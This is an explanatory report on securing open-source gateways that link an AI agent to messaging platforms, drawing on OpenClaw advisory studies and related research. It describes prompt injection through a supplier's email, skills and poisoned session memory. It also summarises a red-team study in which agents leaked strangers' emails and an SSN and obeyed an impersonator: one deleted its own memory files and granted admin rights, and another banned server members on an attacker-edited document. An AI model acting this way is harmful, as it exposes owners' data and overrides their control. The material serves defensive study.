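# Securing open-source gateways that connect one AI assistant to many messaging platforms

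## How a chat message becomes an action on the operator's machine

An agent gateway is a long-running program that connects messaging platforms such as Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp to an AI agent and its tools. The agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, requests an action, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. The operator is the person or team who installs and configures the gateway and is responsible for what it does. Operators usually run the gateway on a machine they control, such as a laptop or a rented server, and message the agent from a phone.

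A plain chatbot can only produce text, so an attacker who manipulates it gets little more than a bad answer. An agent gateway can also have a shell (the command line through which a program can run other programs), accounts to act from and access to people's files. Most people who install OpenClaw, the best-known gateway, expect a smarter chatbot but end up running a local gateway process, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*.

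A gateway also resembles a chat bridge, a program that copies messages from one service to another, such as from an IRC channel to a Discord server. A false message inserted into a bridge is shown to people as text, while the same message in an agent gateway may lead to a command running on the operator's computer.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program is allowed to do. A gateway can know exactly who sent a message and still have good reason to refuse it because the sender is a stranger. Both checks belong at a trust boundary, a line where the gateway must check data or requests because one side is less trustworthy than the other.

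### OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and NanoClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later. By March 2 the project had 247,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 advisories by mid-April. An advisory reports a security flaw in a product and, once public, lists the affected and repaired versions. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026, with faster setup, a new interface and cloud sessions that several people can share.

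Hermes Agent comes from Nous Research, a venture-funded AI company. A single background process connects to every platform the operator has set up, and by default it refuses anyone the operator has not listed or approved. The summary in Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* gives the total as "21+ messaging platforms". The comparison table in the company's *Messaging Gateway* has 28 rows, but some platforms have two rows because there are two ways to connect to them.

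NanoClaw handles the messaging platforms in a host process and runs the agent in a separate container for each active session. A container is a packaged environment with its own view of files and processes. A new installation can exchange messages only through the local terminal, and the operator adds platforms one at a time. An earlier version of NanoClaw's *Channels overview* lists 17 platform adapters. The September 2026 revision also names Mattermost and Dial, a service for phone calls and texts, so the total would be 19.

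OpenClaw's list has 30 entries. These totals measure slightly different things because, according to OpenClaw's comparison with Hermes Agent, the catalogs mix vendors, login routes and types of plugin.

### The parts of a gateway

The outermost parts are the platforms' own servers, which the operator does not control. An adapter is the code that connects the gateway to one messaging platform, and OpenClaw calls the connection a channel. Every platform has its own login, message format and account labels, so each adapter has to handle these correctly for its own platform. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one gateway process per machine holds all the messaging connections.

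The agent core sits behind the adapters. It assembles the text the model will read, calls the model and dispatches its tool calls. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so the assembled text leaves the operator's machine, although an operator can also host a model locally. The tools run on the operator's machine or in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, network addresses and processes a tool can reach. OpenClaw can also use tools on other devices, called nodes. For example, a phone connected as a node can provide access to its camera and location.

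The control plane consists of the interfaces that change the gateway's configuration, permissions and connections. In OpenClaw, a desktop app, a command-line program and a web page reach it through a single network port, which by default accepts connections only from the same machine. A new device must go through pairing, in which the operator approves a short-lived code or request before the gateway admits a new sender or device. OpenClaw can automatically approve direct connections from the same machine. Ordinary chat messages don't need the control plane, but anyone who gets into it can rewrite the rules that apply to every chat message. Suwansathit and colleagues note that a compromised gateway gives an attacker access to every component it mediates.

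Many adapters come as plugins, separately packaged code that the gateway loads. OpenClaw includes Telegram and its own web chat in the core installation and supplies nearly all its other channels as plugins. In both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, plugins run unsandboxed inside the gateway's process, according to the same OpenClaw comparison. Installing a plugin therefore means trusting its author with everything the gateway can access.

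### From Telegram to the adapter

Suppose somebody opens a Telegram chat with the operator's assistant and types "send me last month's invoice". In Telegram, the assistant appears as a bot, an account that a program controls. The gateway relies on Telegram having authenticated the person at login, and it cannot distinguish the account's owner from a thief using their unlocked phone.

Telegram gives each bot its own credential, a unique token that the adapter includes in every request. Anyone who copies the token can send messages as the bot and can try to collect messages meant for it.

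Telegram holds the invoice request on its servers until the adapter receives it, for up to 24 hours. The adapter can poll, opening an encrypted connection to Telegram and asking for anything new. Or the operator can register a webhook, so that Telegram sends each event to the gateway in an HTTP request. Forgery is much easier with a webhook. A polling adapter chooses which server to call, but a webhook address has to accept requests from outside, so anyone who learns the address can send a request formatted like Telegram's. To guard against this, the operator can set a secret when registering the webhook, and Telegram will include it in a header of every request. The secret only works if the adapter compares that header with its stored value.

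The message arrives as an "update", a structured record with its own number, the message text, and details of the chat and the account. The adapter translates this record into the gateway's common format so that the rest of the program can handle Telegram and Slack messages the same way. At this stage NanoClaw also turns the account into a namespaced user ID, which identifies the platform it came from, so that accounts with the same number on two platforms don't become the same user.

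### The sender check

A sender is the platform account that a message came from. Telegram describes that account with a numeric ID, a first name and, optionally, a last name and a username. The platform assigns the numeric ID and the user cannot change it, so it is a stable identifier. The names and username are mutable identifiers, meaning that the user can change them. They are the easiest part of the path to fake, because anyone can set their display name to the operator's, and another person may be able to claim a username that the operator gives up.

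The check should compare numeric IDs rather than usernames. OpenClaw offers four settings for direct messages on Telegram. The default is pairing. The others are "allowlist", which admits only accounts on the operator's list of senders or groups that may reach the agent; "open", which lets any account that finds or guesses the bot's username give it commands; and "disabled". For a bot with a single owner, the advice is to use an allowlist of numeric IDs. OpenClaw's setup program now asks only for numeric IDs. Older installations may still have usernames on the list, and a repair command tries to look up the matching IDs.

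Under the default setting, a stranger who asks for the invoice gets a notice instead of an answer. E2B, a vendor of cloud sandboxes, reproduces the notice in its setup guide. The notice states that access is not configured and gives the stranger's Telegram user ID, a pairing code, and the command the bot's owner can run to approve the code. Approval turns a recognized account into an authorized one. But the code shows only that somebody controls the account, so an operator who approves it without finding out who that is has authorized a stranger. In Hermes Agent, the codes expire after an hour. NanoClaw reverses the exchange. Its setup program shows the operator a six-digit code, which the operator sends to the bot from Telegram.

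Nous Research separates who can reach the bot from what each person may do with it, and lets the operator divide admitted senders into administrators and regular users. At present the division applies only to slash commands, which are typed instructions such as /model that change how the bot works, so a regular user can still ask the agent for the invoice in plain words.

### Choosing the conversation

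Suppose the sender is the operator, who is on the allowlist. The gateway now has to decide which conversation the message continues. In OpenClaw, the adapter does this by computing a session key, a label that identifies the conversation history the message joins. If the operator spent yesterday discussing one client, the model can use that history to infer that "last month's invoice" probably means that client's invoice. OpenClaw handles one run at a time for each session key, so two messages in quick succession do not interfere with each other's tools or records.

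The session key routes messages but grants no permission, because knowing or guessing someone else's key doesn't prove who a person is. A more common danger is that the adapter gives two people the same key by mistake. The model may then use one person's history to answer the other, even though both legitimately passed the sender check.

### What the model reads

The agent core next assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it responds. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the context opens with a system prompt that combines OpenClaw's base instructions, a section on skills, the contents of certain startup files, and any settings specific to the run. The earlier conversation and the new message follow. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the gateway loads into the agent's context. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw gives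 a loaded skill's instructions the same trust as the operator's. A person who writes a skill can therefore influence what the agent does with the invoice without sending the agent a message.

The model receives all of this as text, and the files and web pages it opens later in the run are added to the same text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose the agent looks for the invoice in a mailbox and opens a supplier's message that, below the figures, tells the assistant to forward the rest of the folder to another address. The operator's account was genuine and the sender check worked, but the supplier's text is falsely presented as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that an attacker at this stage does not need to run any code or get around any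 policy, because controlling what the model treats as true is enough to cause tool calls.

### The tool call

A model can open a file only by producing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, it might request a search of the documents folder for "invoice" and the name of the month. The agent core checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which declares the format of its inputs, then runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model picks a file from the list of matches and issues another call to send it. The schema check will catch a missing file name or a word where a number should be, but it does not check whether the operator would want that file sent to that chat.

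How much damage a bad tool call can do depends on where it runs. The version of OpenClaw that Suwansathit and colleagues studied handles file reads and web fetches in its own process and passes shell commands to a separate, privileged process on the user's machine. That process checks the command against a list of allowed commands, looks for a recorded approval, and then runs it. If sandboxing is on, the command runs inside a container. Sandboxing is off by default, however, and the command then runs directly in the machine's own shell with full access to files and processes. At this point, safety depends on the model having chosen the right action, because an action induced by an attacker reaches the tool in the same form as one the operator wanted. In the researchers' view, the runtime has no basis for telling them apart.

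NanoClaw runs the whole agent in a container from the start. The agent can write to a folder for its session and a folder for its group, and it can read some shared code. It can find the invoice only if the operator has made the file accessible to the container or connected a service that holds it. The agent has open network access unless the operator restricts it. The NanoClaw project tells new users that a sandbox is "not a guarantee that every action is safe". An agent that is allowed to read invoices and send messages can still send the wrong invoice to the wrong person without leaving its container.

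### The reply

The file and a line of text travel back through the adapter to Telegram. NanoClaw always sends a reply through the adapter that received the message. Before delivering anything, the host process, which runs outside the agent's container, checks that the agent has permission to write to that destination. The destination can matter as much as the file, because the invoice reaches one account in a private chat but every member of a group, including people who could not have asked for it themselves. Recipients trust the bot's name at the top of the chat, and somebody with a stolen token can write under that name.

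OpenClaw also saves the exchange in the session's transcript, which the model reads when the next message arrives. If the supplier's planted sentence was saved along with the invoice, the model can read it again in later runs. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore count session history among the places an attacker can poison.

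## Why risk grows with the number of adapters

Every adapter has to make the same kinds of checks that the Telegram adapter made on the invoice request. A gateway that supports 15 platforms may contain 15 versions of that code, all leading to the same agent. Someone who gets past the Slack adapter's checks can ask for the same files as someone who gets past Telegram's, so an operator's protection is only as good as the weakest adapter in use.

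### The study of 470 OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw has the largest public record of adapter failures. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied its 470 advisories dated between January 31 and April 15, 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by February 16. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, and 247 more over the next six and a half weeks.

The researchers sorted the advisories by attack surface, the part of the system through which an attacker can interact with it. They defined ten surfaces and compared a February snapshot of the advisories with the full set in April. They also read the code changes that fixed some of the flaws to work out what had caused them.

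| Attack surface | What it covers | February | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connection | The network port used by the gateway's own components and the operator's programs | 40 | 121 |
| Channel input | The adapters: sender allowlists, session keys and webhook checks | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | The rules on which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | The step from the model's request to a running tool | 40 | 69 |
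| Container boundary | The sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugin and skill distribution | Installing other people's plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Context window | Everything the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | The machine's files, shell and network | 0 | 3 |
| Model provider | The connection to the company that runs the model | 0 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | Messages from one agent to another | 0 | 1 |
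| Total | | 190 | 470 |

Adapters accounted for 18% of the advisories in February and 25% in April. Of the 280 advisories added between the two snapshots, 84 concerned adapters.

The study also maps each surface to the stages of an attack where it is useful. Adapters appear at the first two of six stages, in which an attacker gets malicious content into the system and then uses it to change what the model treats as true. The damage comes later, so the severity of an adapter flaw depends heavily on what the agent behind it can do.

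The paper breaks down in detail only the first 35 of the 119 adapter advisories. In 13 of these, the adapter let people past an allowlist because it trusted a name that its holder could change. In 10, the adapter failed to authenticate webhooks. In the other 12, it leaked credentials or passed injected content to the agent. The paper attributes all 119 to a single recurring cause, the use of changeable names as identity. The breakdown does not support so broad a claim, since only 13 of the 35, or 37%, fit that description.

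### Did separate code cause the repeated mistakes?

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repeated mistake to how developers wrote the adapters. Each developer worked from one platform's documentation, with "no shared identity validation primitive" and no shared library for checking webhooks. Each had to decide which account field to trust, and many made the same wrong choice.

Their main evidence is two repairs. The Nextcloud Talk and Telegram adapters use different platform interfaces and field names, but both accepted a name that the sender could change. The correct identifier was already available in each case, and both repairs consisted mostly of deleting code. The researchers conclude that the cause was the project's structure rather than any one developer's oversight, and that a shared function, "implemented once and audited once", would have prevented all 13 allowlist flaws.

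This last claim is doubtful. The project's own tests for both adapters confirmed that matching by name worked, which suggests the developers wanted it as a convenience. If they had written one shared function with the same aim, it might have accepted names on all 15 platforms. The audit would still have had to catch the mistake, and with more work, an audit of 15 separate functions could have caught it too.

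The adapters were not completely separate, since the paper's description of OpenClaw's architecture places the allowlist check in a common file. However, the project had no common rule about which field an adapter may treat as the sender's identity. The explanation is plausible, but the study covers one project and has no comparison with a gateway that shared its checks from the start, so it cannot show how many of the flaws a different structure would have prevented.

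Authorization errors kept appearing in individual adapters after the study ended. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a flaw that, until version 2026.6.6, let WhatsApp group IDs satisfy an allowlist meant for senders. On September 26, the threat-intelligence company OffSeq published records of two other flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) describes a Slack flaw that let people the operator had not allowed trigger the agent from a group direct message. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100582* (2026) describes a missing authorization check in the Microsoft Teams adapter.

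### Separate checks and shared checks

A small calculation shows what a project gains by sharing its checks. Suppose a gateway has 15 adapters and each needs three checks: whether the message came from the platform, which account sent it, and whether that account may use the agent. Suppose also that each piece of checking code has a 5% chance of containing an error, a figure invented for illustration.

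If every adapter has its own code, 45 pieces of code could each contain an error. Assume for now that errors are independent and that each piece has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all 45 are correct is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so the chance of at least one error is about 90%. If all the adapters call the same three pieces of code, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

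*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for AI agents. When any single agent's proposal was enough to trigger an action, the probability of compromise was 0.24 with one agent and 0.86 with seven. If the seven agents were compromised independently, the formula would give 1 − 0.76⁷, or 0.85. These figures show how fast the total risk rises when one failure is enough, but they don't indicate how often adapters fail, because the paper measured agents.

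The drop from 90% to 14% overstates the benefit of sharing code, because the expected number of flawed adapter checks stays the same. With separate code it is 45 × 0.05, or 2.25. With shared code the expected number of errors is only 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, but each error affects all 15 adapters, which again gives 2.25 flawed checks. Failures are rarer with shared code but larger, averaging almost 16 flawed checks when there is at least one error, compared with 2.5 for separate code.

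The benefit also depends on how many adapters an operator uses.

| Adapters in use | At least one error, separate checks | At least one error, shared checks | Expected flawed adapter checks, either design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 37% | 14% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 54% | 14% | 0.75 |
| 15 | 90% | 14% | 2.25 |

Someone who talks to the agent only through Telegram relies on three checks in either design, so sharing helps them only if it makes those checks better. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for all 15 adapters, benefit much more because they have three pieces of code to review instead of 45, and one repair fixes every adapter. Sharing alone leaves the expected number of flawed adapter checks at 2.25, but if the maintainers spend the time they save on closer review, and this cuts the chance of an error from 5% to 1%, the expected number falls to 0.45.

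When adapters share code, one mistake can break all of them at once. *Hermes Agent Nousresearch Hermes Agent*, a page on the aggregator stack.watch, lists a path traversal flaw in a file that Hermes Agent's platform adapters share. Such a flaw lets an attacker make the program reach files outside the folder it was supposed to use. This one was in a function that extracts media from messages, so any adapter that relied on the function could inherit it.

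Adapters still have to do some of the work, because platforms sign webhooks and label accounts differently. Even a shared check can give the wrong answer if an adapter passes it the wrong label. The security firm Trail of Bits found a related problem when it audited OpenClaw in 2026, where one recurring source of flaws was that the same entity had several internal names, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own recap.

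### Why real errors are not independent

At an error rate of 5%, we would expect fewer than one of the 15 adapters to trust a changeable name. Suwansathit and colleagues report that 12 did. Independent mistakes at that rate would be very unlikely to affect so many adapters. The developers were working on the same project and wanted the same convenience for its users, and some may have started from an existing adapter's code.

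GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026) describes a later case involving only two adapters, Slack and Zalo. Both could keep accepting an old webhook secret after the operator had reloaded the secrets.

When errors come in groups like this, the chance of at least one is lower than 90%. In the extreme case, every adapter repeats any mistake that one adapter makes, and the chance falls to 14%, the same as with shared code. But the maintainers then have to fix the mistake in 15 places, while shared code would need only one repair. OpenClaw's name-matching flaws came close to this extreme, because similar mistakes appeared across adapters and had to be fixed separately.

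### What advisory counts measure

The study describes 15 adapters both when it reports 35 adapter advisories and when it reports 119, so the increase doesn't show that more adapters bring more risk. The average number of advisories per adapter rose from 2.3 to 7.9. Testing whether risk grows with the number of adapters would require comparing versions of a gateway that support different numbers of platforms, which the study doesn't do. The claim rests mainly on the arithmetic and on the fact that every adapter contains checks that can fail.

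Advisory counts also depend on how hard people look. In mid-February, the security company AISLE reported that its autonomous AI system had spent a couple of weeks finding 15 of the 73 OpenClaw vulnerabilities then public. OpenClaw calls itself the most-watched AI agent project in the world and describes a numbered flaw in its software as "a career trophy" for the finder. The project has an interest in attributing its advisory count to this attention, but the timing of the reports fits that explanation fairly well. About 12 advisories a day appeared in late February, compared with roughly four a day between April 15 and April 30, when the total rose from 470 to 535. OpenClaw credits its own security work for a fall in incoming reports, but researchers running out of flaws that were easy to find would have had the same effect.

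These flaws vary widely in severity. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 602 OpenClaw advisories published by May 15 and examined the 446 whose vulnerable source code they could recover. About two thirds of these were rated medium (250) or low (50), while 134 were high and 12 critical. Severity also differs between surfaces. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the gateway connection had the most critical and high-severity advisories, 54 of its 121, although adapters had almost as many advisories overall.

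Counts of OpenClaw's security advisories vary with what is counted. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reported on March 10 that OpenClaw's own page listed 255 advisories. A security firm had identified 170 that had no CVE number, an identifier from an international list of publicly known vulnerabilities. Many company security tools track flaws by CVE number, so they could miss these advisories. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, uses different counting rules and puts the total in public trackers at "100+" advisories for the project's first five months of wide use.

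Duplicate advisories inflate the totals. GitLab's *GHSA-cjg8-85gj-v9q2* (2026) is a withdrawn duplicate advisory for a flaw in the adapter for Feishu, a workplace messaging service. The Trail of Bits audit produced 27 private advisories for 24 confirmed flaws, according to ClawBeat's summary. But a search by product name could miss the September Slack flaw, because its record lists the product as "slack" rather than "openclaw".

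An operator's risk depends partly on which platforms they connect and which version they run, so even an accurate count of flaws would not measure it. A Slack flaw doesn't expose a gateway that has never connected to Slack, and installing the repaired version removes the flaw. Gooding notes that one public tracker of OpenClaw advisories added the repaired version numbers after researchers warned that people could mistake the counts for unpatched exposures. The OpenClaw project says most of its security work addresses threats from multiple users that most of its users never encounter.

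Known attacks are even rarer. The aggregator page *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* listed 401 CVE records for OpenClaw by June 2026. Eleven had a known public exploit, and none appeared in the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This is somewhat reassuring, although an attack on a home server could easily go unreported.

### Evidence from other agent systems

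Hermes Agent is the closest comparison, because it supports a similar number of platforms. *NousResearch hermes-agent Vulnerabilities*, a page from the same aggregator, listed 19 CVE records for it by June 2026, compared with OpenClaw's 401. The number of adapters can't explain a gap that large. Differences in attention and in how the two projects publish flaws probably account for much of it. Many of the Hermes records note that the vendor did not respond to the person who reported the flaw, whereas OpenClaw published hundreds of advisories itself.

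The later list on stack.watch has 41 records for Hermes Agent in 2026. Five name adapters for chat platforms: one each for SimpleX, Matrix, Discord and Feishu, and one for both Slack and Mattermost. Three more concern the webhook adapter, the HTTP interface and the shared adapter file. These eight make up about a fifth of the list, compared with a quarter of OpenClaw's advisories in April. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and the list is incomplete. It begins on May 24 and omits an April record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. That record, *CVE-2026-7113* (2026), describes missing authentication in the Hermes webhook adapter.

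The flaws in Hermes Agent's adapters are familiar kinds of mistake. In the Discord adapter, the flaw was in the function that decides whether a user is allowed. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-17432* describes an access-control flaw in the SimpleX adapter that an attacker could trigger by manipulating a contact's ID. Hermes Agent already had a shared adapter file, but both faulty checks were in the adapters' own files. This fits Suwansathit and colleagues' explanation, because shared code cannot prevent a mistake in a check that each adapter still implements separately, though two cases from one other project are weak evidence.

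A short public record of vulnerabilities doesn't show that a product is safe. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products, one for resolving software issues on GitHub and one for building chatbots. These products had gone through stricter development and review than open-source agents usually do. The testers still ran their own commands on the systems hosting both products, and found weaknesses similar to those in open-source agents.

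## Deciding who may share a gateway

Operators can limit what an undiscovered flaw exposes by deciding who shares a gateway. This decision comes before any settings, because it determines how many gateways to install and which accounts and files to connect to each one.

An agent has one set of tools and uses them for whoever messages it. If the operator connects a mailbox so the agent can find invoices, anyone who can message the agent can try to get it to open that mailbox. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

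The operator should start by grouping people by mutual trust. A workable test is whether each person in a group would accept every other member reading their conversations with the agent and using every file and account it can reach. Two colleagues who get on well may still fail this test because they don't want each other to see their salary letters.

### One trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw's rule is one trust boundary per gateway. The project supports a gateway that serves a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, preferably running under its own operating-system account or on its own machine. It does not support sharing a gateway or agent among people who distrust each other or may be hostile. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration files counts as a trusted operator.

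By default, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. If an employee discusses a pay dispute with one agent, a colleague can ask a different agent to look for it. Putting the colleague's agent in a sandbox restricts what it can look up. Putting only the employee's agent in a sandbox doesn't help, because agents outside a sandbox can still read its transcripts. The operator can restrict this access, but OpenClaw provides those settings to keep one assistant's roles apart and still calls for separate gateways when users may be hostile.

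OpenClaw also has named roles, but they don't separate tenants, meaning customers or groups whose data must stay apart. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, a role controls which other people's sessions someone can see, which agents they may use, and the maximum permissions of their connection to the gateway. If the operator leaves out the role settings, none of these limits apply. Even with roles in place, the agent acts with its own tools, so a person whose role hides a colleague's session may be able to ask an agent with a shell to read the file where the gateway stores it.

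Session keys don't separate tenants, because conversations with different keys share the same tools and credentials. A developer who writes as liyouqi tried to keep users apart inside one OpenClaw process with session keys and tenant labels, but gave up the plan after reading the security documentation. The developer concluded that OpenClaw had no bug and that they had framed the problem wrongly. They moved to several isolated containers on one machine, which they found the best balance for 5 to 20 people.

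### How Hermes Agent and NanoClaw draw the line

OpenClaw's rule is mainly about people, while Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* concentrates on a model that an attacker has already turned against its owner. It names the operating system as the only security boundary against such a model. Approval prompts, output filters and lists of permitted tools all run inside the agent's process and examine text that the attacker may have influenced. A list of forbidden patterns also can't catch every destructive shell command, because there are endless ways to write one.

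By default, Hermes Agent runs commands directly on the host, without isolation. The operator can send shell commands and file operations to a container or another machine, but plugins, skills and the tool for running generated code stay on the host. Alternatively, the operator can put the entire agent process in a sandbox, which Nous Research requires for an agent that reads inbound email, the open web or channels with many users.

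The policy treats everyone on an adapter's allowlist as equally trusted. Operators who want to give people different capabilities should run separate instances with separate allowlists. OpenClaw gives similar advice.

Other Hermes documentation is sometimes less strict than the policy. Nous Research's *Security* describes eight layers of protection and counts command approval as a security boundary, although the policy says it is not one. Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* agrees with the policy. It describes command-blocking rules as protection against an agent's honest mistakes and recommends an isolated environment for containing a hostile agent. The policy is the safer guide because it also determines which failures the project will treat as vulnerabilities.

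NanoClaw is designed on the assumption that prompt injection will eventually succeed, so it limits what a hijacked agent can reach, according to its *Security model*. Each session runs in its own container, and the real credentials stay outside it. A vault on the host adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent can use an account but cannot copy its key.

In NanoClaw, sessions in the same agent group share a writable folder that includes the agent's memory. A stranger in one session could plant an instruction there that affects later sessions for everyone in the group. The project therefore tells operators to keep their code and deployment credentials out of any group whose agent talks to strangers.

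Some comparisons of these designs come from the projects themselves, which compete for users. OpenClaw argues that putting all of Hermes Agent in a virtual machine protects the host but doesn't protect the agent's components from each other. The Hermes policy supports this, warning that any plugin can read credentials in the agent's memory, but the same is true of OpenClaw's plugins. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* proposes keeping credentials in the gateway and running commands in a sandbox or on another machine, but the operator has to set this up.

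In a comparison table, OpenClaw contrasts its own roles with Hermes Agent's practice of trusting all admitted users equally. The table makes the difference look larger than it is, because OpenClaw's roles do not isolate tenants, according to its security documentation.

NanoClaw's *Don't trust AI agents* argues for giving personal, work and family agents separate containers. It also claims that an agent cannot escape its container however the operator configures it. That claim is too strong, because containers on one machine normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and a kernel flaw can let a program escape. An operator can also give a container access to the wrong folder.

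### Choosing how far to separate people

An operator has four main choices.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What people still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared gateway | The group, from outsiders | Tools, credentials and, by default, transcripts | One installation to configure and update |
| Separate agents in one gateway | Each agent's work, from ordinary mix-ups | The gateway process, its credentials and its plugins | More settings to maintain |
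| A gateway for each operating-system user | Each group's files and processes, from the other groups | The machine, its kernel and its administrator | Separate bot accounts, credentials and updates |
| A gateway on each host | Each group, even if an attacker takes over another group's machine | Any account or network connected to both | Another machine to pay for and maintain |

Separate agents are the easiest step up from a shared gateway, but they can give a false impression of isolation. Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup* reports that one gateway shared 14 secrets across 15 agents, and that work agents could see the token for the operator's personal Telegram bot. It also describes single gateways as simple and effective for beginners, with one configuration and one set of logs. Operators lose that simplicity when they split a gateway.

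If each group's gateway runs as a separate operating-system user, the kernel blocks it from opening another group's private files, whatever someone gets the model to try. This works only if the gateways run without administrator rights, because a gateway that can use sudo, which runs commands as the administrator, can read everyone's files.

Containers offer similar separation on one machine. OpenClaw's *Fleet* describes a tool that creates "cells", each a complete gateway in a container with its own credentials and channel accounts. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* calls for one cell per tenant. The tool is experimental, so its commands may change without warning. The operator also has to connect each tenant's messaging accounts separately.

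A separate host gives the strongest protection of the four, but only if the operator also separates the credentials. Gateways on separate hosts still share a mailbox if they both log in to it.

### A family chat, a company Slack and a public Discord server

Suppose the owner of a small software company wants an assistant in three places. In the family chat it should manage a calendar and find school letters. In the company's Slack it should work with source code and customer records. On a public Discord server it should answer questions about the product from anyone who joins.

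If one OpenClaw gateway serves all three, a visitor on Discord can describe an error and ask the agent to check whether anyone has mentioned it before. With tools enabled and the default settings, the agent can search every transcript in the gateway, so the visitor doesn't have to forge an identity or find a flaw in the code to expose private information. One transcript may contain a child's medical appointment, and another a customer's password that an engineer pasted into Slack.

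Each pair of groups fails the trust test, so the owner needs three gateways. The employees have no reason to see the family's letters, and a relative who forwards a malicious message should not put customer records at risk. Neither group would want strangers on Discord to use its files.

The number of gateways depends on the people rather than the platforms. If the company's only other employee were the owner's spouse, the family and the company might reasonably share a gateway, and two would be enough. A family that uses both WhatsApp and Telegram needs only one. A company whose agent can read payroll files may need an extra gateway for the people who handle them.

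The Discord server's members don't trust each other either, so giving them their own gateway protects the family and the company from them but doesn't protect the members from one another. The owner should remove anything that one member could use against another. The agent needs the public product documentation and a way to reply, but no shell, no private files and no memory that carries over between members. A spending limit is also sensible, since all members draw on the same model budget.

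The Discord gateway should run on a separate rented server because strangers can message it. The company's gateway should run on a machine the company controls, and the family's can run at home. The owner can use all three, but each needs its own bot accounts and credentials. The owner will have to install every update three times, and the Slack assistant won't be able to flag a meeting that clashes with the school play.

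NanoClaw could handle part of this in one installation by giving each audience a separate agent group. But the messaging connections would still run in one host process, so a serious flaw there could affect all three groups.

### What happened when strangers shared an agent

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six OpenClaw agents that many people could message. Each ran on its own virtual machine in the cloud. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and belonged to two Discord servers, where they could talk to their owners and other people. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers tried to break them.

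The agents had unrestricted shell access, sometimes with sudo, and no tool restrictions. They could also rewrite their own instructions. The paper presents eleven case studies, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents largely resisted.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash complained about a lost email, claimed to be short of time, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails and later the full text of nine, all unrelated to the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number from a fictional owner's mailbox, but when it was asked for the whole email, it supplied the text with the number still in it.

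A researcher changed their Discord display name to the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash compared user IDs and refused. When the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted the files holding its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

In another attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members. Ash then removed people from the server. When the researcher tried to use the document to make Ash follow other instructions, Ash refused about half the time, but always gave in after the researcher reworded the instructions.

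The agents did resist some attacks. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, and one agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake authority tags. But a refusal is weak evidence of safety, because several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The study was designed to show that such failures can happen, and it doesn't estimate how often they do.

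### What survives the maintainers' objection

Steinberger objected on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had used sudo, disabled guardrails, given the agents broad shell access and run them without sandboxing, then described the results as if this were the default setup. He added that OpenClaw suits "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent with untrusted people also shares its tools.

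The complaint about presentation is partly fair. In the original February text, Shapira and colleagues disclosed the shell access and the lack of tool restrictions, and described them as choices made for the project. But their account of the setup didn't mention that OpenClaw advised against such use, and their abstract referred to "realistic deployment settings". In the later version, they acknowledge that they departed from the default settings and did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and they call the result a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

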